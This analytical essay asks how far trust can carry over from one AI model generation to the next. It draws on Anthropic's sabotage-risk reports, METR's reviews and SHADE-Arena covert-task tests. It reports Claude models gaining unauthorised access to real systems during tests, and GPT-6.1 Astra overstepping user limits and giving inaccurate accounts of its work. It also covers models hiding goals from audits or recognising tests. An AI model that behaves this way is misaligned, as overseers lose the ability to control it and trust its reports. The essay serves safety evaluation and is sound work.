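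Anthropic replies that a model at the current frontier would be very unlikely to become this cautious without some intermediate model first failing in a way that revealed the danger. It also takes reassurance from limited work on the internal activity of recent models. The argument about warning signs depends on the similarity between generations. It is reasonable if capabilities grow slowly enough for a model that schemes badly to appear before one that schemes well, but much weaker if one model can be far more capable than the last.

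Anthropic also doubts that Opus 4.6 has the skill to hide. In SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model must secretly complete a side task while appearing to do only its main one, Opus 4.6 succeeded 18% of the time when it could reason in writing and a monitor could read the reasoning. It also made careless errors, such as miscalculating dates and accidentally deleting files, which suggests that it could not keep up a deception across many tests. These errors seem to be better evidence than the SHADE-Arena result, because SHADE-Arena measures covert action, and a model that was only waiting for a better opportunity would not need to act covertly.

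### Whether the new model is similar enough

Anthropic acknowledges that Opus 4.6 differs from Opus 4.5 "to a moderate degree in several ways", but considers the differences too small to have changed the model's alignment dramatically. It also thinks it would probably have caught a smaller change, such as slightly misaligned goals. The public cannot check this because Anthropic removed some details to protect its intellectual property.

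METR saw the unredacted report and received answers to more than two dozen questions. In its first review, METR judged the changes in scale and training significant enough that it could not draw strong reassurance from Opus 4.5's behaviour. It asked Anthropic for empirical support, such as earlier experiments in which changes of this size had not affected alignment-related behaviour. In the updated review, METR describes the changes only as "plausibly significant enough" and no longer asks for evidence.

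METR classed this as a minor issue in both versions, meaning it was very unlikely to change the overall conclusion. During Anthropic's review before publication, METR also reworded one minor issue to reveal less about the changes between the two models. Outsiders therefore have the least information about the main premise connecting one model's record to the next.

Anthropic says that alignment is very sensitive to the details of fine-tuning, the later training that shapes a model's behaviour, and that even small amounts of it can have a significant effect. This also counts against the premise, because two models could be alike in size, method and test scores and still differ in alignment. To deal with this, Anthropic calls for a fresh audit of nearly every new model that goes into wide use. It makes an exception for a small patch to a model it has already assessed, if the patch uses less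 than 5% of the computing power of the original fine-tuning and Anthropic has good reason to expect no substantial change.

### The rest of Anthropic's case

In the report, Anthropic gives two reasons besides its experience with earlier models for expecting its training to produce models without dangerous goals. It avoids very long or open-ended training tasks that might reward a model for seeking power. Its researchers have also tried to create misaligned models on purpose and found it difficult to make them coherent or subtle. In one exercise, they needed intensive extra training to stop a model from readily confessing its hidden objective.

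Anthropic then makes three claims about Opus 4.6 itself:

- Its alignment audit found no evidence of dangerous coherent goals.
- The model is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the audit.
- The model has limited ability to reason out of sight or carry out complex long-term plans, so existing safeguards would make ambitious sabotage very difficult.

Anthropic thinks its prior expectations, the audit and the model's apparent inability to hide its goals would each be insufficient alone. METR agreed with the argument about prior expectations, the audit result and the claim about limited abilities, but marked itself "Uncertain" on whether Opus 4.6 could hide its goals from the audit, partly because the model might recognise artificial test scenarios. This uncertainty is a problem for the continuity argument, which depends most on other evidence when models hide their goals.

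METR still agreed that the overall risk was very low but not negligible. Its two major objections were that evaluation awareness and the recurring cheating made the alignment evidence weaker than Anthropic supposed, and that Anthropic had little evidence about the upper limit of the model's abilities and relied mainly on a small staff survey. METR also learned that Anthropic's SHADE-Arena experiments had methodological problems and that the model's true score was probably lower than the published one. This made METR slightly less worried about sabotage and slightly more worried that other experiments contained errors nobody had caught.

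METR adds that it was more confident because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That evidence did not exist when Anthropic released the model. Anyone deciding how much to trust a model before its release can only use the predecessor's record instead, as the continuity argument does.

The reviews were not fully independent, because Anthropic could veto their publication. METR described this arrangement as part of a pilot and wanted to move away from it. METR says the information it removed did not support any of its major conclusions.

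### Earlier models as judges of later ones

Anthropic also used the earlier models' record to justify letting them judge their successor. Opus 4.5 and older Claude models conducted or scored parts of the audit of Opus 4.6. Anthropic trusted them mainly because people spent dozens of hours reviewing their output. Opus 4.5's good behaviour in real deployments gave Anthropic some further assurance that the model had not subtly sabotaged the evaluations.

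Opus 4.5 also helped with the case about training. Anthropic gave it detailed information about each training environment and asked it to score, from 0 to 100, how likely the environment was to encourage power-seeking or attempts to reshape the wider world. No environment scored above 18. METR learned that this scan had failed to run on 4% of the environments, though a basic human check suggested that these were no more worrying than the rest.

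If Opus 4.5 had been secretly misaligned, several parts of the case would have failed together. Its good record would have been misleading, its successor would have been more likely to be misaligned too, and its scores could have hidden the misalignment.

Suppose, as an invented example, that an old model audits a new one, and there is a 2% chance that the old model is secretly misaligned. If it is, the new model has a 50% chance of being misaligned too, and the old model passes it regardless. If the old model is sound, the new one has only a 2% chance of being misaligned, and the audit catches 95% of such cases. An aligned new model always passes. After a pass, the chance that the new model is misaligned is 1.1%. If an unrelated judge that catches 95% of misaligned models had run the audit, the chance would be about 0.15%. Roughly nine-tenths of the 1.1% comes from cases where the old model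 is misaligned.

Human review is a better basis for trust than the old model's record because it does not depend on the same family of models. Reviewers are likely to catch a judge that makes frequent mistakes, but they could spend dozens of hours checking and still miss one that is dishonest only about a few important cases, for the same reason that a short trial misses rare failures. METR recommends using several different language models for important reviews such as the scan of training environments, ideally with people verifying the results.

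The strongest support for these audits comes from trials on models that Anthropic had deliberately made misbehave. Such trials provide something that most tests lack, which is an estimate of how often a system known to be bad would pass:

- Human investigators, using some of the methods that Anthropic later applied to Opus 4.6, identified the problem in a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to be subtly misaligned.
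- An automated audit found concerning behaviour in seven of ten versions of Claude Sonnet 3.5 that had instructions to act strangely. One of the three misses involved a model quietly underperforming at research, which is relevant to sabotage.
- The automated audit rated all four mistrained versions of Claude Sonnet 4 as less well aligned than the corresponding normal versions.
- A person working with an auditing agent picked out three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 trained to sabotage Anthropic, and did not flag two harmless ones.

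All these models were weaker than Opus 4.6, and Anthropic worked extensively to make the fault hard to find only in the Haiku exercise. The results therefore show that the methods catch most clumsy or moderately hidden faults, but they are weaker evidence of how well the methods work on a capable model that is trying to avoid detection.

### When the argument lapses

Anthropic lists thirteen assumptions on which the report depends and, for each, a development that would call it into doubt unless further evidence came in. These are the ones most relevant to carrying trust forward:

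| Assumption | Example of what would undermine it |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has audited every new model in wide use | a newly fine-tuned model goes into broad use, even if only inside the company |
| The audit can find dangerous goals | a model that has been through an audit attempts something unexpected and egregiously misaligned |
| New models have not outgrown the audit | reasoning improves by at least as much as it did in three months of early 2025 |
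| Models are poor at subtle sabotage | a model scores above 60% on SHADE-Arena |
| Progress is gradual | a model has five times as much reinforcement learning as its predecessor, or gains as much from pretraining as five times the computing power would bring |
| People take part in critical safety research | models do nearly all the work in some area, and no expert reviews it closely enough to spot serious problems |
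| No major government relies heavily on Claude | credible evidence emerges that a language model is heavily influencing a government's high-stakes decisions |

Conditions like these can exclude real models. In its pilot report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) found that Opus 4.1 met the conditions for coverage but Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 did not. METR largely accepted the newer list but wanted Anthropic to restore one assumption from the pilot: that no other major AI developer was using a Claude model at scale in a way that gave the model more opportunity for sabotage than it had at Anthropic.

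The thresholds are useful because they let an outsider argue that the case has expired. They detect sudden changes better than slow ones, because each model in a series could stay just under the limit for reasoning or training, and the last could still be very different from the first.

### The arithmetic of a chain

Small risks accumulate over such a series. Suppose each new generation has a 3% chance of changing for the worse without anyone noticing. If the chances are independent, the probability of at least one such change in n generations is:

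1 − (1 − 0.03)^n

A developer could be right to say of each new model that it is probably as well aligned as the last, and still be wrong about at least one of them. If each model has an independent 3% chance of being less well aligned than its predecessor, the chance that this happens at least once in ten generations is 1 − 0.97^10, or about 26%.

The 3% is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. If a better audit caught two-thirds of these changes, the chance per generation would fall to 1% and the total to just under 10%. A later generation might also undo the damage, so the tenth model could be fine even if the fifth was not. But a bad generation that helped to train or judge its successors might make further bad changes more likely, and the chances would no longer be independent.

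Heavy use of each model provides little evidence about how likely the next generation is to go wrong. A million conversations with Opus 4.5 are a great deal of evidence about Opus 4.5, but only one example of how Anthropic's training turns out. The sample size for estimating how often a new generation goes wrong is the number of generations. Even ten good generations in a row would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a chance of up to about 26% that the next one goes wrong, and that assumes any earlier failure would have been discovered.

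### From February to August 2026

Anthropic repeated the continuity argument in its *Risk Report* of February 2026, a broader assessment of all its models, and gave the same rating for sabotage. In April, Anthropic (2026) assessed Claude Mythos Preview, a much more capable model, and included a section on experience with prior models. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, describes the jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview as equivalent to several release cycles. A jump that large is hard to reconcile with the assumption of gradual progress in the February list.

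The belief that serious misbehaviour would come to light was soon tested too. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during tests of their hacking ability. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. In August, the company found a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Opus 4.6.

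Anthropic published its argument about Opus 4.6 without knowing that an early version of the model had already broken into a real system. The break-in does not refute what Anthropic wrote about Opus 4.5, and one incident in a test is different from persistently pursuing a hidden goal in ordinary work, which would leave many more traces. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. But seven months passed before anyone noticed the January incident. Mowshowitz makes a similar objection about the first three, which Anthropic discovered only after events at OpenAI prompted it to look.

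People also disagree about whether the incidents were relevant warning signs. A model that believed it was in a simulation might have been trying to complete the exercise it was given. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz relays a complaint from Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic. Calvin says the company told Congress that the incidents were best understood as a result of the misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals, and later retreated from that position. The dispute shows the problem with not having said beforehand what would count against the argument.

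### The August 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covers the company's models as of mid-July, including Mythos 5 and a stronger internal system called Model 2. It raises the risk rating for misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed the change to the cybersecurity incidents. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's individual claims still implied a very low risk, but the company chose the higher rating because it had become less certain. On that reading, the incidents made Anthropic less confident in its case as a whole but did not lead it to abandon any particular premise.

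Anthropic kept the argument from earlier models but narrowed its wording. In February, it applied the argument to coherent misaligned goals. In August, it used the record of earlier models to argue against unknown severe "pervasive" misalignment, meaning misalignment that would appear across a broad range of situations. Anthropic treats misalignment that depends on a particular context as a separate risk, and is less confident in ruling it out. Mowshowitz objects that the context could be the model's confidence that it is not in a test. A model that behaved well until it was safe to misbehave would seem to belong in this category, which the argument from earlier models does not cover.

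Within its narrower scope, the record of earlier models is still an important part of Anthropic's argument. Anthropic gives four reasons for thinking that pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. It says that experience with earlier models and the alignment audit each make such misalignment "unlikely", while deliberate attempts to train misaligned models and the details of how it trained the models in question each make it only "somewhat unlikely". Experience with earlier models thus counts for about as much as the audit of the model itself. Mowshowitz accepts parts of the argument from experience but worries that Anthropic relies on it too heavily.

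Anthropic has also become more open about the assumption of gradual progress, listing as a limitation that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. It can also be hard to tell whether a model is similar to the last one, as with Model 2. Mowshowitz notes that it is only 1.5 points ahead on one index of capability, which he equates to about a month of progress. On a measure of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. An allocator who used the index would think the old record carried over almost intact, while one who cared about automated research would be less sure.

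METR published two reviews of the August report. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the report, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic again had a veto but required no redactions. According to Mowshowitz's summary, METR questions the report's methodology but affirms that the risk is low.

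METR had much more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026). It agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic had described the danger point as progress at twice the pace it had before AI accelerated it. If METR's suspicion is right, the old record that the continuity argument relies on would go out of date sooner, because faster progress means larger differences between successive models or more generations in a year.

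### Medical devices cleared by similarity

Since 1976, United States law has let medical devices inherit trust in a comparable way. Under section 510(k) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a manufacturer can sell a device by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale, called the predicate. The two must have the same intended use, and any technological differences must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. Most applications contain no clinical data. AI devices, such as software for finding tumours in scans, usually reach the market by this route.

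A newly cleared device can serve as the predicate for the next, forming a chain of clearances. In *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip*, Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013) traced an artificial hip back to 95 earlier devices spanning more than five decades. Its manufacturer, DePuy, did not have to test the hip in a clinical trial before selling it, and later withdrew it because it failed too often.

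Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen (2011), in *Medical Device Recalls and the FDA Approval Process*, examined 113 recalls from 2005 to 2009 in which the device could have caused serious harm or death. About 71% of the devices had come through 510(k) and 19% through the stricter premarket approval process. But far more devices go through 510(k), so these shares do not show that a device cleared through 510(k) is more likely to fail.

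*Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (Kadakia, Dhruva and colleagues, 2023) provides more telling evidence on the continuity argument, because it examines whether a device's problems recur in its successors. Of the 510(k) devices studied that had the most serious class of recall, about 44% had a predicate with a recall of the same class. Devices with such predicates were roughly six times as likely to have a serious recall themselves. Some kinds of device are riskier than others, which could explain part of the link. Even so, a predecessor's record seems informative, and a bad record should count against the successor as readily as a good one counts in its favour.

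The clinical evidence for AI devices is often limited. *Not all AI health tools with regulatory authorization are clinically validated* (Chouffani El Fassi et al., 2024) found no published clinical validation data for 226 of 521 authorised devices, or 43%. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) found that 60 of 950 AI devices had been recalled, with 182 recalls in total. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, when the device's own record was short and trust in it depended most on its predicate.

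The analogy with general-purpose AI models favours Anthropic in some ways, because it audits its new models and compares them with a recent predecessor. But an AI model can behave differently when it recognises a test, which a hip replacement cannot do. Regulators also have thousands of cleared devices and a public list of recalls, from which researchers can estimate how often similarity to an earlier device is misleading. An AI developer has perhaps a dozen generations of its own models and decides for itself which of their failures count.

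## Deciding who gets the role, or whether anyone does

Once an allocator has estimated how likely each system is to be reliable, it can ask which candidate is best (a comparative question) or whether any candidate is good enough to work without the usual checks (an absolute question). Ranking the candidates answers only the comparative question. However poor the candidates are, one will rank first, so an allocator that only ranks will always give the role to some system.

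### How sure the allocator has to be

Suppose the company looking for a system to approve code changes gains b if the system it picks is reliable and loses L if it is unreliable. Both amounts compare with carrying on as before, with people reviewing every change. If p is the probability that the system is reliable, the expected gain from granting the role is:

p × b − (1 − p) × L

This is above zero when p × b > (1 − p) × L. Moving the terms in p to one side gives p × (b + L) > L, so the company should grant the role only if:

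p > L / (b + L)

Let b be 1 and L be 9, perhaps because the damage an unreliable system would do before losing its authority is nine times the value of the reviewers' time a reliable one would save. The threshold is then 90%. After the easy test, A stood at 90.3% and B at 70.6%, so A qualifies by 0.3 points. The test added only those 0.3 points, since A started at exactly 90%. If the company had started at 89%, the same pass would have left A at 89.3%, and the company should have refused. The decision therefore depends almost entirely on the prior, which nobody could justify to the nearest percentage point.

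A larger possible loss raises the threshold but leaves the ranking alone:

| Loss if unreliable (gain = 1) | Threshold | Qualify after the easy test | Choice if the company only ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 66.7% | A and B | A |
| 9 | 90% | A | A |
| 19 | 95% | neither | A |

With a loss of 19, a company that only ranks candidates would still appoint A, at an expected loss of 0.94, which is almost as much as it would gain if A turned out to be reliable.

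In odds form, the rule requires the odds of reliability to exceed L / b. A company can use this to work out how informative a test would have to be before paying for it. With a loss of 19, A's odds have to rise from 9 to above 19, which takes a likelihood ratio of about 2.1. B's odds have to rise from 2.33 to above 19, which takes a ratio of about 8.1. The easy test's ratio of 1.03 is too low for either, while the strict test's 19.6 is high enough for both.

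Once both systems qualify, comparing them becomes useful, but the more reliable one isn't always the better choice. Suppose the loss is 9, both systems have passed the strict test, and B's lower price raises the gain from a reliable B to 1.2. B's expected gain is then 0.98 and A's is 0.94, so the company should choose B, even though A is more reliable.

The company can also change the role instead of the evidence. If it let the system approve only low-risk changes, as Vercel does, the gain might fall to 0.5 and the loss to 2, which would lower the threshold to 80%. A passes that comfortably. The threshold rises if only the gain shrinks. A system that saved 0.1 and could still lose 9 would need to be 98.9% likely to be reliable.

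Developers choose between the same two standards when they describe risk. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report gives both the absolute risk from Anthropic's models and the marginal risk, which is the risk they add given that other developers' models exist. Because marginal risk is comparative, every developer in a dangerous industry could truthfully report that its own was small.

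### When the prior is a range

The company assumed its 90% prior for A. Suppose it will commit only to a prior between 80% and 95%. After the easy test, A's probability of being reliable lies between 80.5% and 95.1%. The threshold for a loss of 9 falls inside that range, so the company cannot tell whether A qualifies.

A company that wants to maximise expected value needs a single probability. If it gives every prior in the range equal weight, the average is 87.5%, which the test raises to 87.8%. That is too low to grant the role if the loss is 9, but high enough if the loss is 6, where the threshold is 85.7%.

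Under a worst-case rule, the company judges A by the least favourable prior in the range. The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave this rule its standard formal treatment in 1989. At 80.5%, A fails whether the possible loss is 9 or 6. With a possible loss of 6, the expected result is -0.37. The company would appoint A only if the possible loss were below about 4.1. For possible losses between 4.1 and 7.2, the two rules lead to opposite decisions.

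The case for the worst-case rule is that the company has no particular reason to weight the priors equally, and an inflated reputation might have raised the whole range. But the bottom of the range may be as hard to defend as the average, and anyone can block any system by widening the range far enough. The rule also favours whichever option seems to have the more certain outcome. The example treats the reliability of human review as known, although Vercel's reviewers had often approved changes without comment.

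This dispute is unimportant when the evidence is informative. If A passes the strict test, the range shrinks to between 98.7% and 99.7%, and A would get the role under both rules even with a loss of 19. When the evidence is uninformative, the range stays almost as wide as it began, and the decision can depend on the company's attitude to uncertainty.

### Two hospitals with the same score

An estimate of 90% can rest on years of careful records or on a guess. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *The AI Evaluability Gap*, treat confidence as a property of the evidence a decision-maker holds and not of the system. They write the rule for taking a decision D on evidence E as:

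Conf(D | E) > τ(D)

Conf measures how well the evidence warrants the decision, on a scale from 0 to 1. The organisation must set the threshold τ in advance, and τ is higher when mistakes would be more serious. Srivastava and Sah compare this threshold to the standard of proof beyond reasonable doubt.

Srivastava and Sah's main example compares two hospitals that use the same diagnostic model and both report 94% accuracy. The first hospital introduced the model through a randomised rollout, so it can compare results with and without the model. It also records when clinicians override the model, watches for drift and keeps an audit trail. The second let clinicians use the model wherever they found it helpful and has only the accuracy figure. Srivastava and Sah conclude that only the first hospital can defend, with high confidence, its decision to use the model.

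Bayes' rule leads to much the same conclusion. If clinicians mostly consulted the model on easy cases, a poor model could also have scored 94%, so the score is uninformative. A randomised rollout makes that explanation much less likely. So it is unclear what a separate measure of confidence adds for an allocator that has already worked out its likelihood ratios properly. Srivastava and Sah say that Conf is not a probability about the world, yet they accept a Bayesian posterior as one way to represent it and leave how to measure it to future work. Their idea is most useful as a warning to allocators that have only a headline figure.

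It also gives an allocator options besides yes or no. When confidence falls short, Srivastava and Sah suggest gathering more evidence, postponing the decision or adding controls to compensate. They also separate the decision to let a system operate from the decision to keep paying for it, so a safe system with no demonstrated benefit could be approved to operate but denied further funding.

Setting the threshold beforehand matters most in close cases. A company that already liked A could settle on a loss of 9 after seeing the result, when a loss of 10 would have put the threshold at 90.9% and excluded A. *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (Pistillo and Stix, 2025) recommends that United States defence and intelligence agencies write down what results they expect from tests for scheming, and then compare the actual results with them. An agency that did this could find that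 no model on offer was acceptable. The agencies could also put the expected results into contracts for prototypes, and award the production contract only if the model achieves them.

Pistillo and Stix know of no test that can establish that a model is reliable. They propose something like a background check, in which testers look for reasons to doubt the model. An agency would then start the model on low-stakes, unclassified work and gradually extend its role. A clean background check is weak evidence if unreliable models would often pass it, so the gradual start may be the more valuable part of the proposal.

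### Sixteen opinions about Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic had an absolute standard in place before it tested Opus 4.6. Under its safety policy at the time, a model crossed a threshold called AI R&D-4 if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. Anthropic would then have to make a written case that it had reduced the risks from misaligned goals to an acceptable level. The threshold concerns capability, so falling short of it would be reassuring but would not show that the model behaves well at the work it can do.

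Opus 4.6 had saturated most of the automated tests for this threshold, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff to decide that the model had not crossed it. The survey asked whether better tools and software could turn the model into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Eleven people thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do the job.

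Several of the five who disagreed with the majority had given other answers that seemed inconsistent, such as doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks even with help. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection. In the published result, none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

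METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examines how Anthropic used the survey in its February Risk Report. METR learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question in the follow-up. It originally counted this as a significant issue because Anthropic had treated the missing answer as a no. METR prepared a second version of the review because it expected Anthropic to correct the wording.

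The answer options were a more serious problem. The lowest was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who put the chance at 1% and someone who put it at 45% would have ticked the same box. Suppose, as in the example of the code reviewer, that a wrong decision would do 19 times as much harm as a right one would do good. Anthropic would then need to be 95% sure that the model was below the threshold, but ticking the box showed only that a respondent was more than 50% sure. More people ticking it would not help, because they were all judging the same model and none of them could have expressed the confidence that the decision required.

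The survey's wording may also have nudged people towards reassuring answers. Staff read at the start that the survey was one of the main inputs to the decision, and the heading above the key question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk. METR had no reason to think these conversations put strong pressure on anyone, though it saw only summaries of them.

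METR also doubts that people can judge such things accurately, because of its own randomised trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much Opus 4.6 had raised their productivity, with estimates ranging from 30% to 700%.

Even a perfect survey would have left a gap in the argument, because AI systems could speed up AI research dramatically without fully replacing researchers, for instance by running all the experiments while people chose the direction. METR therefore said it was uncertain whether ruling out full automation was enough to call the risk low.

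Despite all this, METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, based on its own measurements of the model and on months of public use without any credible report that the model had substantially automated a dangerous field. METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's original evidence. The months of public use came after the release, so they support Anthropic's conclusion but don't show that Anthropic had good enough grounds for it in February. An allocator that reviews its past decisions only by how they turned out would not notice when it had decided on inadequate evidence.

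Anthropic did not claim to be sure and described the model as being in a "gray zone", partly because of a test in which models make a piece of software run faster. Opus 4.6 achieved a 427-fold speedup with an experimental scaffold. That was more than twice its result with the standard scaffold and well above the 300-fold mark that Anthropic equates to 40 hours of expert work. The company therefore prepared the sabotage report that a model over the threshold would have required. This was a way to reduce L in the formula, because a mistaken judgement about capability would matter less if the safeguards were already in place. The protection depended on the quality of that report, which relied partly on the record of earlier models.

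METR recommended that future surveys include an option such as "<1% chance", use neutral wording and have more respondents. By November 2026, the judgement had become harder, and METR found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed a separate early warning threshold for automated research.

### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it would not go ahead with the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model meant to do longer and harder tasks with less human help. OpenAI objected to how the model behaved. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model had become better at completing complex tasks but worse at staying within the limits users set.

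Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model sometimes carried on with a project without asking for permission, used external tools when this was unsafe, and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had and had not done. These faults bear directly on elevated trust because a company that stops checking a system's work has to rely on the system to stay within its authority and to report honestly when something goes wrong.

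Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that OpenAI had made GPT-6.1 Astra less "lazy", meaning less likely to give up when a task became difficult, but that it is hard to train a model to persist through obstacles without also training it to overstep limits. A buyer who ranked models by how many tasks they finished could therefore have preferred Astra for the same persistence that made it risky to leave unsupervised.

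*'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (The Free Press Journal) reports that the model did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, which the original news report did not identify. But OpenAI explained its decision by referring to an absolute standard. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Jain as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

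Doing no worse than the predecessor would have been a low standard in any case. Mint reports that the UK's AI Security Institute had found the predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, more likely than two older OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. A developer that only requires each new model to be no worse than the last could keep whatever faults the last one had.

OpenAI's tests seem to have been informative because the model failed them, and misbehaviour is harder to explain away than a clean record. Outsiders can judge little else, because the coverage omits the scores, the pass mark, and whether OpenAI set the pass mark before it saw the results.

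OpenAI also had relatively little to lose by waiting. It had begun releasing GPT-6 Astra at the start of the month, so the gain from releasing the new model was only its improvement over a model customers could already use. When b is small, the threshold is high. A developer with nothing else to sell would have had more to lose.

The decision covered public release. Jain said OpenAI keeps a particularly high bar for models it releases to users, which implies that a model can fail that bar and still meet a lower one for internal work. Digital Trends reports that OpenAI planned to investigate what had gone wrong and keep refining the underlying model, so GPT-6.1 Astra or a descendant could still be a candidate later.

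### When refusing is also dangerous

The threshold formula assumes that an allocator can refuse every candidate and be no worse off. If refusing has a cost c, the company should grant the role when p × b − (1 − p) × L > −c, which gives:

p > (L − c) / (b + L)

With a gain of 1 and a loss of 19, the threshold is 95% when refusing causes no loss. It falls to 90% if refusing causes a loss of 1, and to 70% if it causes a loss of 5, in which case even B would qualify after the easy test. If refusing would be as bad as appointing an unreliable system, the threshold is zero, so any chance that the system is reliable is enough to justify appointing it.

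Greenblatt's argument about deferring to AI systems has this form, with much higher stakes. In the essay on deference that Redwood Research published in February 2026, full deference means AI systems do virtually all the work of developing their successors, handling outside threats and making strategic decisions. Greenblatt expects that people will eventually be unable to control very capable systems, and that developers who insist on doing the work themselves will fall behind those who defer. If there is very little time and no way to gain more, he thinks full deference is probably the best strategy left. He does not defend this claim at length, and he says that deferring in a rush carries huge risks and that more time would be much better.

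Greenblatt would hand over to systems only slightly more capable than the work requires. He expects weaker systems to be less likely to scheme and easier to oversee, and thinks they would still work many times faster than people. They could be imperfect as long as they were able to make their successors better aligned and wiser than themselves. He calls this condition a "Basin of Good Deference", and is fairly confident that something like it exists but unsure how hard it would be to reach. With a good start and about a month's lead over rivals, he tentatively gives the systems a better than 90% chance of managing the risks.

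He would defer once deference looks better than the alternatives, which he calls the indifference point. He accepts that deferring at that point could become extremely risky as time runs out. In a bad enough emergency, he thinks it could make sense to defer to systems that are probably scheming. Another essay, *Can we safely automate alignment research*, gives related reasons for handing over safety research: the work may be enormous and urgent, and it seems unwise to count on any of the alternatives.

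Greenblatt assumes that developers deal with scheming separately. This matters because he believes scheming would account for most of the remaining danger for a careful developer with months to spare. His 90% is therefore conditional on a good start, and an allocator has to multiply it by the chance of getting one. With a hypothetical 20% chance that the systems were schemers, the overall chance of success would be at most about 72%.

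Greenblatt is also very uncertain how to estimate the chance that deference would go well. People could not check the results of the hardest tasks, such as setting an overall strategy for AI risk, so testers would have to extrapolate from easier ones. He expects behavioural tests to help developers improve their systems but not to provide high assurance. An allocator in this position would have a wide range for p, and its threshold would depend on its guess about c.

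Some critics doubt the plan could work even if the systems were honest. *Training AI to do alignment research we don’t already know* summarises an objection from Eliezer Yudkowsky and John Wentworth, two writers on AI alignment, as "garbage-in, garbage-out". People want AI systems to do alignment research because they do not know how to do it themselves, so they may train the systems to repeat human mistakes. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* adds that early successes might leave little margin for error if the systems suddenly failed.

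A related worry is that safety researchers disagree so much that nobody could tell whether an AI system was reasoning well. Greenblatt replies that human researchers would bring the same disagreements to the work, so this is not a reason to prefer them. He also suggests using several systems that reason in different ways. His reply is persuasive about disagreement, but less so about errors that all the researchers share, because the systems could inherit those too.

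A developer also has an incentive to overestimate what would be lost by refusing, because a high estimate justifies going ahead. Greenblatt himself worries that companies are biased towards building more capable models and might use safety as an excuse, and that a company might ignore its own AI systems' advice to slow down. Part of the loss can also come from other developers making the same calculation. If two companies each feared that the other would hand over control first, both could lower their thresholds and go ahead, even though each would have preferred that both wait.

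## How being chosen leads to being chosen again

An allocator whose tests are uninformative can look at what other allocators have chosen. Suppose a company knows nothing useful about systems A and B except that forty companies let A merge code without review and five let B do so. If it picks A, the next company sees a count of forty-one to five, and A's lead grows whether or not A is more reliable.

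Allocation of trust is self-reinforcing when receiving trust once raises the chance of receiving it again, regardless of reliability. Sociologists and economists have studied similar processes among scientists, songs and competing technologies, and a September 2026 study looked for one among AI agents. None of this work measured how allocators grant high-trust roles, so applying it to those decisions is an inference.

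### The Matthew effect

The best-known name for this process is the Matthew effect, which the sociologist Robert Merton took from a verse in the Gospel of Matthew in which those who have receive more and those who have not lose even what they have. *The Matthew Effect in Science* (Merton, 1968) draws on Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates, who repeatedly told her that famous scientists get too much credit for their work and unknown scientists too little for comparable work. This happened mainly when people of unequal rank wrote a paper together or made the same discovery independently. The laureates had gained from the pattern, which makes their testimony more credible than a complaint from its victims would be, but interviews cannot show how large the effect is.

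Merton thought that fame also affects what scientists read. Any one chemist read only about 0.5% of the articles in chemistry journals, and an author's reputation was an easy way to choose among them. Readers expect a famous author's paper to be important, so they read it with special care and get more out of it, which makes their expectation seem correct. Similarly, a company might spend a week adjusting its instructions for a well-known coding agent that was performing badly, but give up on an unknown one after an afternoon.

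Resources also go to those who are already recognized. Merton reports that six American universities awarded 22% of doctorates in the physical and biological sciences, but 69% of the doctorates earned by future Nobel laureates. These figures fit his account, although the universities may simply have admitted the most promising students.

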